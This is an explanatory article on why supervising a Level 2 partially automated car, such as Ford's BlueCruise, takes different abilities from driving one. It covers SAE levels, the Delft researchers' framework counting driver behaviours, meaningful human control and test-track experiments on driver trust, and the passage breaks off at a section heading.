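# Supervising a partially automated car: why it takes different abilities from driving one

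## What the driver of a partially automated car is asked to do

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, classes this arrangement as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Ford's BlueCruise, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems. Supervision takes up much of a motorway journey and involves watching the traffic and the system, judging whether the system will cope with what lies ahead, and taking over when it will not or when it makes a mistake. Vehicle handling is the direct control of the car with the steering wheel and pedals.

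Researchers at Delft University of Technology have argued that supervising a partially automated car takes different abilities from driving one, and that drivers do not reliably have the abilities that supervision needs. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) described a mismatch between what automation requires of drivers and what drivers can do, partly by counting the behaviours that each level of automation requires. This mismatch could have several causes. A driver may never have learned to supervise, may be unable to keep it up for an hour, may not know the system's limits, or may know them and pick up a phone anyway. Training might help a driver who never learned to supervise, but do little for one who knows the limits and ignores them.

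### One motorway trip

BlueCruise is an example of a Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the version in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E after two fatal crashes. The trip described below is illustrative, but its technical details come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

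The driver steers up the slip road and joins the traffic by hand. BlueCruise switches on only if lane markings are visible on both sides, the car is centred between them, and the driver is looking at the road ahead and applying some turning force to the wheel. Adaptive cruise control then holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance behind slower traffic, while lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both depend on a forward-facing camera at the top of the windscreen and on radar units behind the bumpers.

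For the next half hour the driver may hardly touch the controls, but still has to read the traffic, watch for debris or a merging lorry, decide when to overtake and where to leave the motorway, and check that the car slows when it should.

Then the vehicle in front swerves into the next lane, revealing a broken-down car stopped in the driver's path. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this deliberately because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and braking hard for no reason endangers surrounding traffic. The car's separate collision warning and automatic emergency braking may react, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking to recognise a stationary target with enough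 confidence at high speed in conditions such as darkness.

If those functions stay inactive too, the driver gets no signal. An error or limit that comes without warning is a silent failure, and the driver has to notice it unaided. Here the driver has to see the stopped car, realise that their own car is not braking for it, check the next lane, and then brake or steer. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a stopped car that comes into view 150 metres ahead is less than five seconds away. Reading the owner's manual would have been of limited use. Ford warns there that adaptive cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but does not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

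The case of the stopped car is not a system failure in the official terminology. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, and excludes momentary lapses that follow from the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. Its example of a failure is a camera fault that stops a feature from detecting lane markings reliably, so the feature displays a malfunction message and disengages. This is easier to supervise than the stopped car because the message prompts the driver to act.

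### The SAE levels, and where Level 3 begins

The scale is based on the dynamic driving task, SAE's term for everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. The table describes the first four levels in plain words, following SAE International's *J3016* (2021).

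| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards and responding | When the system can no longer cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver already has control |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver does the other | Driver | Driver takes over at once |
| 2, partial automation | System does both | Driver, who also supervises the system | Driver takes over at once |
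| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver takes over after a request from the system or an evident fault in the vehicle |

Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car above Level 0, because it acts only for a moment. At Levels 1 and 2, the system detects enough to follow a lane or a leading car, and the driver has to handle everything it misses. The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* added simpler descriptions of the levels. It describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 3 as automated driving under defined conditions. SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions.

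Levels 2 and 3 can feel identical from the driver's seat, since in both the car steers and controls its speed. They differ in who must watch the road. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarises Level 2 for the public in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request. The system must also keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. A Level 2 driver has no such guarantee and must be ready to resume the whole task immediately.

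SAE assigns a system's level according to its design and the instructions to its user, regardless of what the user does. If a driver reads messages while a Level 2 system is running, the system is still Level 2, and the driver is neglecting a role they still have.

### Hands on the wheel and hands off it

According to SAE's chart, anyone using a Level 2 feature is driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. PAVE, a public education campaign on automated vehicles, reproduces the chart in its handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

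BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode, and the driver must keep watching the road in both. In the hands-required mode, the system shows a first visual alert after 15 seconds without any turning force on the wheel. This mode works on any type of road at speeds up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode works only on certain motorways with detailed mapping, at speeds up to 80 mph, and uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. If the driver presses the accelerator to go above 80 mph, the car returns to the hands-required mode, and the driver has to notice the change and hold the wheel again.

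National rules confirm that a car's automation level does not determine whether the driver must hold the wheel. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, while the United States has never formally prohibited it. A driver in China could therefore be required to hold the wheel of a Level 3 car even though the car is responsible for watching the road, while an American driver could lawfully let go of the wheel in a Level 2 car, where the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

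Carmakers are now expanding hands-free Level 2, which the trade calls "Level 2+", although this is not an SAE level. S&P Global reports that it is spreading faster than Level 3, helped by United Nations regulation R171, which allows hands-free motorway driving and system-initiated lane changes if the car constantly monitors the driver. This shows what carmakers offer but not how many kilometres drivers cover with the systems switched on. The instructions to drivers have changed less than the technology. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven makers' manuals, websites and press releases from around 2017 and found mostly general phrases about staying attentive and "in control", though Tesla and BMW added that hands must stay on the wheel. Ford's manual for the 2022 Mach-E reads, "You are responsible for keeping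 your eyes on the road at all times." *Levels of Automation*, from the US carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says that drivers using Level 2 systems must monitor the road and be prepared to take control at any time. Advertising has not always matched the manuals. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes Chinese launch events that promoted "quasi-autonomous driving" and motorists who believed they could nap on the motorway. A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 2 systems takes effect in January 2027.

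### Which parts of driving the system takes over

The Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers in 1985, and SAE's definitions draw on his scheme. The top layer is planning, which means deciding whether to travel, when, and by which route. The middle layer is manoeuvring, which covers decisions such as whether to overtake, give way or move over for a merging lorry. The lowest layer is control, the continuous small corrections of steering and speed that an experienced driver makes with little thought.

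Level 2 automates the lowest layer and the small amount of detection that layer needs, such as finding the lane markings and measuring the gap to the car in front. Most of the manoeuvring layer stays with the driver. Level 3 automates both lower layers within the conditions it is designed for, and leaves planning to the person.

SAE's levels set minimum capabilities, so a Level 2 system may do more than its level requires. Some newer systems start lane changes themselves, a task that belongs to the manoeuvring layer of driving. Their drivers make fewer decisions but have more to check, because they must also catch any lane change that the system starts at the wrong moment.

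Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea from the 1960s onwards, at first for remotely operated manipulators. A computer runs the continuous control loop, and a human gives it goals, watches the results and steps in when necessary. Sheridan later listed five parts of the supervisor's job: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. On the motorway trip, the driver chose the route, set the speed, watched the road, braked for the stopped car, and perhaps learned that the system does not brake for stopped cars at that speed. The driver got no alarm and had under five seconds to respond, whereas an operator in a chemical plant often has minutes to work out what an alarm means.

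### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described the central difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The person they wanted to remove therefore keeps the hardest parts of the work, which nobody designed as a job for a person.

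Bainbridge also argued that physical skills decline without use, as does the working knowledge an operator builds up by controlling a process and seeing how it responds. An operator who mostly monitors has less chance to maintain either. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

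Much of this applies to the Level 2 driver. The system keeps the car in its lane on a clear road, which most drivers could already do without effort, and leaves them to deal with harder situations, such as a stationary car after dark. The argument about practice applies less well, because Bainbridge reasoned from control rooms, where automation may run the process for whole shifts. Someone who uses a Level 2 system on the motorway still parks, drives through town and handles roundabouts by hand, so they may lose handling skills more slowly than a plant operator, or lose only those used in motorway driving. Bainbridge predicted a problem for drivers but did not measure how large it would be.

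One way to deal with inattentive supervisors is to remove the supervising role. Cabrall and colleagues placed this first among six approaches, though fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed addressed it. Level 3 would remove the role for part of a trip, since nobody has to watch the road until the system signals the driver to take over. But carmakers have been moving away from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series in 2026, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

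## The claim that drivers' abilities do not match the task

In a short conference paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Delft researchers Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2018) wrote that automated driving demands supervisory skill from the driver more than vehicle handling skill, so "a mismatch occurs between the demand and supply of the drivers' skillset". When the science magazine Research Outreach (2020) asked Daniël Heikoop, the paper's first author, about emerging problems, he said that regular people have no training in driving Level 2 and Level 3 cars. He added that these cars bring many new tasks, such as supervising the system and collaborating with it.

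Both statements are brief and leave most of the reasoning implicit. Applied to Level 2, the argument needs four premises:

1. At Level 2, the driver's remaining job is supervision.
2. Supervision needs abilities that vehicle handling does not.
3. Licensing and everyday experience mainly give drivers handling ability.
4. Nothing else gives them the rest.

### How well the premises hold

Supervision is a large part of the driver's job at Level 2, but handling the car is still part of it, so the 2018 paper's "rather than" overstates the change. According to *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, drivers become hands and feet free but not necessarily "mind free", and they take on extra monitoring because they must be ready to act when the car nears the limits of its design. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022)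 lists overtaking, merging and roundabouts among the tasks that Level 1 and Level 2 systems leave to the driver.

A more damaging objection is that manual driving already consists largely of watching. Experienced drivers in ordinary cars think little about steering and much more about what might happen next, such as a lorry pulling out or cars braking ahead. Psychologists call this hazard perception, and drivers retain the skill when they move to a Level 2 car. The Delft group's own work supports the objection. Heikoop and colleagues' 2019 list of manual driving behaviours includes identifying distant traffic hazards, reading the road, interpreting the actions of others and estimating the potential for danger. If supervision consisted only of watching for hazards, drivers would already have practised it in ordinary cars.

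Manual driving gives no practice in watching the system, though. In an ordinary car, a driver who sees a stopped vehicle brakes. With BlueCruise switched on, the driver also has to judge whether the car has detected the vehicle, and how long it is safe to wait to find out. A driving instructor does similar work beside a learner, and in many countries needs a separate qualification for it, but the instructor can at least see where the learner is looking. The objection therefore narrows the claim considerably but does not refute it. Hazard perception carries over from manual driving as long as the driver keeps using it, but judging what the system has detected and will do is a new ability.

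The same division applies to licensing. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from universities, industry, research institutes and government discussed the problem. One point raised was that driving tests are outdated and focus on traditional vehicle control. The points raised are the experts' opinions, which the paper's authors do not necessarily share. Driving tests also cover merging and adapting to other traffic, and years on the road teach drivers a great deal about hazards, but neither a test nor long experience in a conventional car involves a lane-centring system. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, accepts that operating a partly self-driving car requires specific skills and that targeted training can help, but reports divided opinion on whether formal training and tests should change.

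Drivers might pick up the missing abilities elsewhere. Ordinary use soon teaches a driver how much distance the car keeps and how it takes a bend, but rare limits are harder to learn. Someone could use adaptive cruise control for years before meeting a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, and the first encounter might be a crash. The car's displays could help, but they are not yet good enough to rely on. Santoni de Sio and colleagues consider the development of interfaces for automated cars to be still in its relative infancy. They describe a review of 340 papers on these interfaces, which found that researchers had mostly studied visual feedback, especially for manual driving and Level 3. Drivers may therefore gain some of the remaining abilities, but nothing supplies them reliably.

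### Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour

In 2019 the Delft group tried to quantify the mismatch. They used a 1983 classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which divides human behaviour into three kinds by how much conscious thought it takes.

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when an experienced driver keeps the car in the middle of its lane through a gentle bend while thinking about something else. Rule-based behaviour follows a rule that the person consciously recalls. For example, a driver reaches an unmarked junction, remembers that traffic from the right has priority, and gives way. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs in unfamiliar situations, such as a driver's first slide on ice, where the person has no ready response and has to set a goal, work out a plan and judge whether it is succeeding.

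"Knowledge-based" is a misleading name, because people resort to this kind of behaviour when they lack the specific knowledge that would make the situation routine. A driver who knows that the car will not brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed can follow a rule of braking early whenever traffic ahead has stopped. Without that knowledge, the driver has less than five seconds to work out why the car is not slowing.

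The three kinds describe how someone performs an action, so the same action can move from one kind to another. Changing gear takes a learner's full concentration but later takes none. An action can also move back. Heikoop and colleagues expect unused skills and rules to deteriorate until the driver has to reason them out again, and they connect this with Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

### Counting what each level requires

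Heikoop and colleagues mapped Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour onto the six SAE levels and counted how many behaviours each level requires. They started with a European driver who has just passed the driving test.

For skills, they used a 2006 list of what candidates need to pass a driving test, from CIECA, an international organisation for driver testing. It gave them 128 skills in seven categories, from checking the oil and tyre pressure to steering, braking and merging into traffic. They took the rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including later changes made with automation in mind. They found 254 rules that concern drivers, some as basic as keeping to the correct side of the road and others about vehicle registration or the size of a load.

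They found no such list for knowledge-based behaviour, so they collected what advanced driving courses in several European countries teach, reasoning that these courses prepare people for unfamiliar situations. This gave them 65 behaviours, including recovering from a skid and driving defensively. The table shows their counts up to Level 2, with totals and changes calculated from those counts.

| Kind of behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Change from Level 0 to Level 2 |
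|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114 to 127 | 114 | −14 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250 to 255 | 250 | −4 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65 to 81 | 81 | +16 |
| Total | 447 | depends on the system | 445 | −2 |

Level 1 has ranges because different systems take over different parts of driving. Adaptive cruise control takes over smooth braking behind another car and several other parts of speed control. Lane centring takes over following the Vienna Convention's rule on position within a lane.

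Most of the added knowledge-based behaviours come from supervision. The examples in the paper are:

- coordinating, cooperating and collaborating with the active system
- understanding how the driver and the system divide the tasks between them
- knowing when it is safe to do something other than driving.

At Level 2 the last of these should be easy, because the system never gives the driver permission to stop watching the road.

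The total number of behaviours hardly changes, falling from 447 to 445. Knowledge-based behaviours increase by about a quarter, from 14.5% to 18.2% of the total, while skill-based behaviours fall by about a ninth. On these figures, a Level 2 driver has about as much to do as a manual driver, but more of it requires working things out.

That comparison understates what automation demands of the driver, because it covers only the time when the system is working. A Level 2 driver must be able to resume control at any moment, and then needs all 128 skills and 254 rules. Adding the 81 knowledge-based behaviours gives a total of 463, which is 16 more than for a manual car. Supervision therefore adds to the abilities a driver needs without permanently removing any. Heikoop and colleagues note that, up to Level 3, the driver has to be able to perform as if driving a manual vehicle. They regard this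 expectation as misplaced because skills fade without use.

### What the counts can and cannot support

Every item in the framework counts equally, so having anti-reflective glasses for night driving carries the same weight as identifying distant hazards, and checking the oil the same weight as steering. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours matter more than others and suggest adding weights in future work. Without weights, a net loss of two items does not show whether driving has become easier or harder.

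Many entries are also inferences. The researchers found very little work on how automation affects driving skill as a whole, so they examined eight driver assistance systems and reasoned about what each would take over. Some of these, such as anti-lock brakes and automatic emergency braking, do not raise a car above Level 0 in SAE's scheme. For Level 2, they used the largest departures from manual driving they had found at Level 1, so the figures of 114, 250 and 81 do not come from studying drivers of Level 2 cars. They state that nobody has tested the framework empirically.

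The way the researchers built the categories is also a problem. The skills come from a driving test list that predates Level 2 cars, and they added no new skills because basic driving courses did not yet cover assistance systems. The skill count could therefore fall but not rise, and anything new about supervision had to go under knowledge-based behaviour. This choice explains part of the shift between the categories. With practice, some supervisory behaviours might become routine, as changing gear does.

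The fall in the number of rules also needs to be interpreted with caution. Lane centring may keep the car where the Vienna Convention requires, but the driver is still driving and has to correct the car if it drifts. The four rules dropped from the count are ones the driver no longer carries out by hand but must still make sure the car follows.

An earlier version shows how much the counts depend on classification. *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018) lists 64 knowledge-based behaviours in four categories, for the road, traffic, environment and car. The 2019 version added a fifth category for the driver, with around twenty entries such as understanding one's own limitations and resting every two hours at night. The total rose only to 65, which suggests that the researchers rearranged or replaced much of the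 earlier list.

The framework counts the behaviours the task demands but does not measure drivers' abilities. Its 65 knowledge-based behaviours for manual driving come from advanced courses that many newly licensed drivers have never taken, so by this standard drivers already fall short in an ordinary car. The counts support the conclusion that Level 2 adds supervisory demands without removing those of manual driving, but they do not show how many drivers fail to meet those demands, or how badly. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, looking back on the framework, place its critical gap mainly around Level 3, where the human is still the fallback.

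### Four gaps behind one word

The possible causes of a mismatch can look alike from outside the car because any of them can lead a driver to fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. The table gives an example of each cause and its remedy.

| Gap | Example on the motorway | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained skill | A driver knows the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle, but has never practised judging how long to wait, and brakes too late | Practice with feedback, for instance in a simulator |
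| Limited human capacity | After an uneventful hour, a driver who is trying to watch the road notices the stopped vehicle too late | A different task, with shorter spells of supervision or more steering left to the driver |
| Missing knowledge | A driver believes that adaptive cruise control brakes for anything in the lane | Clear information before the trip and on the dashboard when it matters |
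| Lack of willingness | A driver who knows the rules reads messages while the system is on | A camera that detects it, followed by warnings, a lockout or a penalty |

One way to identify why a driver failed is to ask what would have prevented the failure. If telling the driver about the car's limit would have been enough, the problem was missing knowledge. If the driver would have watched the road for a large reward, or with a police car alongside, the problem was willingness. If the driver was informed and trying hard, and would have managed after a few hours of practice, the problem was a missing skill. If practice would have made no difference either, the task was beyond human ability.

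Real cases often combine limited attention with choice. Boredom after long supervision makes a phone more tempting, so a limit of attention can lead to what looks like a free choice. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, argue that drivers whose only task is monitoring lose awareness of the situation, which can lead to inattention and distraction, and that this is "not purely by choice". That seems right for drivers whose minds wander, but it is less convincing for someone who starts a film before joining the motorway.

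Other ways of dividing the problem can hide the difference. SWOV's *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?* divides it into mode awareness, calibrated trust, due attention and retention of skills. Mode awareness means knowing which functions are active and which duties remain with the driver. Calibrated trust means trusting the system as much as it deserves. Both depend heavily on knowledge. But "due attention" covers both drivers who cannot keep watching and drivers who will not, and a camera that catches drivers who will not watch may do much less for those who cannot.

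The Delft group has explained the mismatch in different ways over time. In 2018 it used the word "skillset", which suggests that drivers lack training. By 2020, Calvert and colleagues argued that drivers often face tasks they cannot reasonably be expected to perform. If they are right, training drivers to monitor for longer would do little good. Santoni de Sio and colleagues still called for training in 2022, although some of the driving examiners the group consulted doubted that people can learn this kind of task.

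### Meaningful human control

The Delft researchers tied their claim to meaningful human control, a concept from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted a person to keep real control over a weapon's use, not just press a button when a machine recommended it. The 2018 conference paper lists three components from that debate. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the context of an action and whether it is lawful, and be properly trained. Many Level 2 drivers would fall short on the training requirement alone.

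The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reworked the idea in *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems* (2018), proposing two conditions they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, which need not be the driver's immediate wishes. In an example from Calvert and colleagues, a driver who wants to get home quickly would ignore a stop sign, but one would hope that the car stops anyway. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the tracking condition for cars that people can drive manually or with a system such as Autopilot. They ranked reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour. A driver's intention to change lanes is close, while the wider goals of other people and institutions are further away.

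The theory deliberately leaves open whose reasons should count, which makes some cases hard to judge. Everyone on the road would want BlueCruise to brake for a stopped car. But Ford limits such braking because false alarms also endanger people, so the system follows one good reason but not the other.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. They must understand what the system can do and be able to handle it, and they must recognise that they may bear moral responsibility for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and colleagues divide the first requirement into practical skill, or "know-how", and theoretical knowledge, or "know-that", either of which a driver can lack. They add that designers should match the system to its users' technical and psychological capabilities.

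Calvert and other members of the group also devised a scoring method for tracing, which they call an evaluation cascade. It covers four aspects:

- exerting operational control
- the involvement of a human agent
- the ability to understand and use the system
- the ability to understand one's moral responsibility for it.

Assessors rate each person involved on a six-point scale for each of four aspects and keep the highest rating for each aspect. The final score is the lowest of those four ratings.

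As described, a car could pass under this method even if no one person both understands it and feels responsible for it. An engineer might score highest on understanding the system and a driver highest on accepting responsibility, and together they would produce a good final score, even though tracing requires both in the same person.

### Where responsibility should lie

Calvert and colleagues concluded that partially automated cars are in roughly that position. They applied the two conditions to three crashes, two involving Teslas on Autopilot and one an Uber test vehicle, and judged that none of the cars was under meaningful human control. In their view, the drivers could be expected to know they might be held responsible, but not to monitor the car well enough to meet that responsibility. The designers understood the systems' limits and published warnings about them, but did not fully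 accept that they might also deserve blame. The result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where something goes wrong and it is unclear who should have prevented it or should answer for it. Some philosophers dispute that such gaps exist or are new.

There is little evidence about these particular drivers. Calvert and colleagues recorded the driver's state as unknown in both Tesla crashes and as distracted in the Uber crash. They inferred from general research on attention that the drivers could not monitor adequately. But a distracted driver may have been able to watch the road and chosen not to.

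Heikoop and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their framework in 2019. They argued that as automation increases, drivers tend to know less about the system and become less able to perform driving tasks. Other people would then be better placed to satisfy the tracing condition, so responsibility should move from drivers towards designers, or possibly control room operators. The argument is strongest for higher levels of automation. At Level 2 the driver still has to do much of the driving, and the counts show a greater need for knowledge-based behaviour, which could equally be a reason to train drivers better.

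The moral argument for moving responsibility rests on the old principle that people cannot have a duty to do what is impossible for them, so it does not depend on those counts. If people cannot watch an uneventful road reliably for long periods, it is unfair to blame a driver for failing to do so, and more reasonable to look at whoever made safety depend on it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase they borrow from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. The driver absorbs the blame for something they could not control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

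One reply is that drivers accept the duty when they switch the system on. Nobody makes them use it, the manual tells them to keep watching, and they can switch it off when they notice their attention slipping. People who fall asleep at the wheel cannot help what happens next, but we may still blame them for setting off exhausted. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility underlies the Delft account, similarly trace a drunk driver's blame back to an earlier moment when the driver was still in control.

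This reply is strong when the driver has picked up a phone. It also shows that the word "cannot" is ambiguous. People can watch the road for any given minute, and usually do, but they may be unable to do so for every minute of every trip. It is therefore hard to say whether a particular lapse was avoidable. We blame people for momentary lapses in ordinary cars, but a Level 2 system may make such lapses more likely, and the company that designed it could have foreseen that. We can blame the company without excusing the driver, since both may have acted carelessly.

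The reply is weaker where drivers do not know what they are accepting. A driver who read Ford's manual and switched on BlueCruise had agreed to watch the road, but the manual did not mention the 65 mph limit, so the driver could not weigh that risk. Ford had the information and was responsible for telling drivers about it.

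## Knowing what the system can do and when it will fail

Someone driving an ordinary car has to predict what the traffic will do, but already knows whether they intend to brake. A Level 2 driver also has to predict how the system will respond. The driver can see a lorry drifting towards the lane line, but can tell whether the car has detected it only if the dashboard shows this. Carsten (2018) argues that driver and vehicle will misread each other's intentions without mutual understanding, and that the displays of the time fell short of best practice in many respects.

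Even the car's path becomes harder to predict. People who steer know where the car is about to go because they have just turned the wheel. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that drivers looked further ahead when the automation steered than when they steered themselves. The researchers suggest that drivers do this to compensate for losing the predictive signal that comes with active steering, but they did not test this hypothesis directly.

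In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre in response to a hazard later with automation on than in manual driving, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before they were forced to. The researchers found one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but suspect it was due to chance. Drivers using automation may have been waiting to see whether the car would respond, and some of the delay could also be the time it takes to bring the hands back to the wheel.

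### A wrong model, a lost mode and misplaced trust

A mental model is the driver's understanding of what the system can and cannot do and what it will do next. A driver whose model is wrong, such as one who believes that adaptive cruise control brakes for anything in the lane, may watch the road carefully and still let the car run towards a stationary van.

Mode awareness means knowing what the system is doing now, and a driver can understand lane centring perfectly and still lose track of whether it is on. They might switch off the automated steering by nudging the wheel, not notice, and put their hands back in their lap.

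An accurate mental model and good mode awareness do not guarantee calibrated trust. A driver who knows which functions are on and can recite the 65 mph limit on braking for stopped vehicles still trusts the car too much if, after two hundred uneventful trips, they no longer expect that limit to matter.

A written quiz would show whether a driver misunderstands how the system works, and asking them on the motorway which functions are on would show whether they have lost track of its mode. A driver who trusts the system too much would answer both correctly, and their mistake would show only in how late they act.

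### Thirty uneventful minutes, then an obstacle

Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (2018) tested whether drivers who had been told about a system's limits would act on that information. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of those experiments and analyses the drivers' reactions moment by moment.

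Seventy-six people supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg, following another XC90 at up to 70 km/h. The experiments used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person simulates the automation, and a safety driver sat in the back seat. The simulated system made no mistakes during the half hour.

The researchers told all 76 participants about the system's limits, 16 through written instructions and 60 through more detailed classroom training. They asked participants to supervise continuously, as in normal driving, and to intervene whenever necessary. They also gave examples of situations the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away repeatedly or for too long received a visual reminder, which escalated if they ignored it. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder after 5 seconds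 without contact and a stronger one after 10.

At the end of the half hour, there was an obstacle in the lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable replica of a car. Drivers could first see it as they came over a crest, when it was about 11 seconds and 206 metres away. The lead vehicle then hid the obstacle until it was about 3 seconds and 60 metres away, when the lead vehicle swerved out of the lane. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

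Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. Afterwards, all participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. The table shows the crashes by group, with percentages calculated from Pipkorn and colleagues' counts.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Told to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| No hands-on requirement | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a replica car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
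| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Inattention in the final seconds cannot explain the crashes, because all but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel, 28 were touching it as the situation began to develop, but this did not help. About a third of those who crashed never had a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

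### Why looking was not enough

The timing suggests that many drivers saw the obstacle and waited. The typical driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching it, and this hardly differed between high-trust and low-trust drivers. But low-trust drivers began to steer a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

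The drivers who crashed misjudged whether the car would respond in time, a judgement that supervision adds to driving. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the automation to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. An eye-tracking system could have confirmed that they were looking at the road, but not what they expected the car to do.

Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation based on how quickly an object grows in the driver's view as it gets closer. A manual driver responds to that growth by braking or steering, while a driver who expects the automation to respond tolerates more of it before acting. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the vehicle ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait because that system never slows for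 traffic.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. In a separate analysis of where drivers had looked during the preceding half hour, 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Looking in the final seconds was therefore not enough, but inattention earlier in the drive may have left some drivers less prepared.

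The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Drivers gave them after the event, when hitting or avoiding the obstacle could have influenced their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Everyone in these two experiments used automation, so the results do not show how many manual drivers would have crashed. The participants also knew they were in a study on a closed track, and may have waited longer to intervene than they would on a motorway. The 28% crash rate is therefore a poor guide to how often drivers would crash on real roads. But the experiments show that someone can know about a limit, see the hazard and still wait for the car to act.

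### What changed when the car gave a warning

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a later test-track experiment in which drivers used a simulated system that did not need supervision. Shortly before roadworks came into view, the system issued a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. All the drivers took over and avoided a collision. They drove through the roadworks much as they did after a period of manual driving, whether the automation had been on for 4 or 14 minutes (durations from Pipkorn, 2021).

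Another experiment in the same programme again used the stationary object behind a swerving lead vehicle, but this time drivers received a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before they would have collided, and none of them crashed.

Drivers could evidently steer round an obstacle when they knew they had to, which supports the view that the drivers who crashed in 2018 had failed to recognise the need to act. But besides getting a warning, the later drivers were using a system that took full responsibility until it handed control back. Early warnings are also hard to provide at Level 2, because a car can warn only of something it has detected.

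The later work does not rule out a benefit from holding the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that it might help when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver may counter-steer by reflex. It might also discourage drivers from picking up a phone.

### Losing track of the mode on real roads

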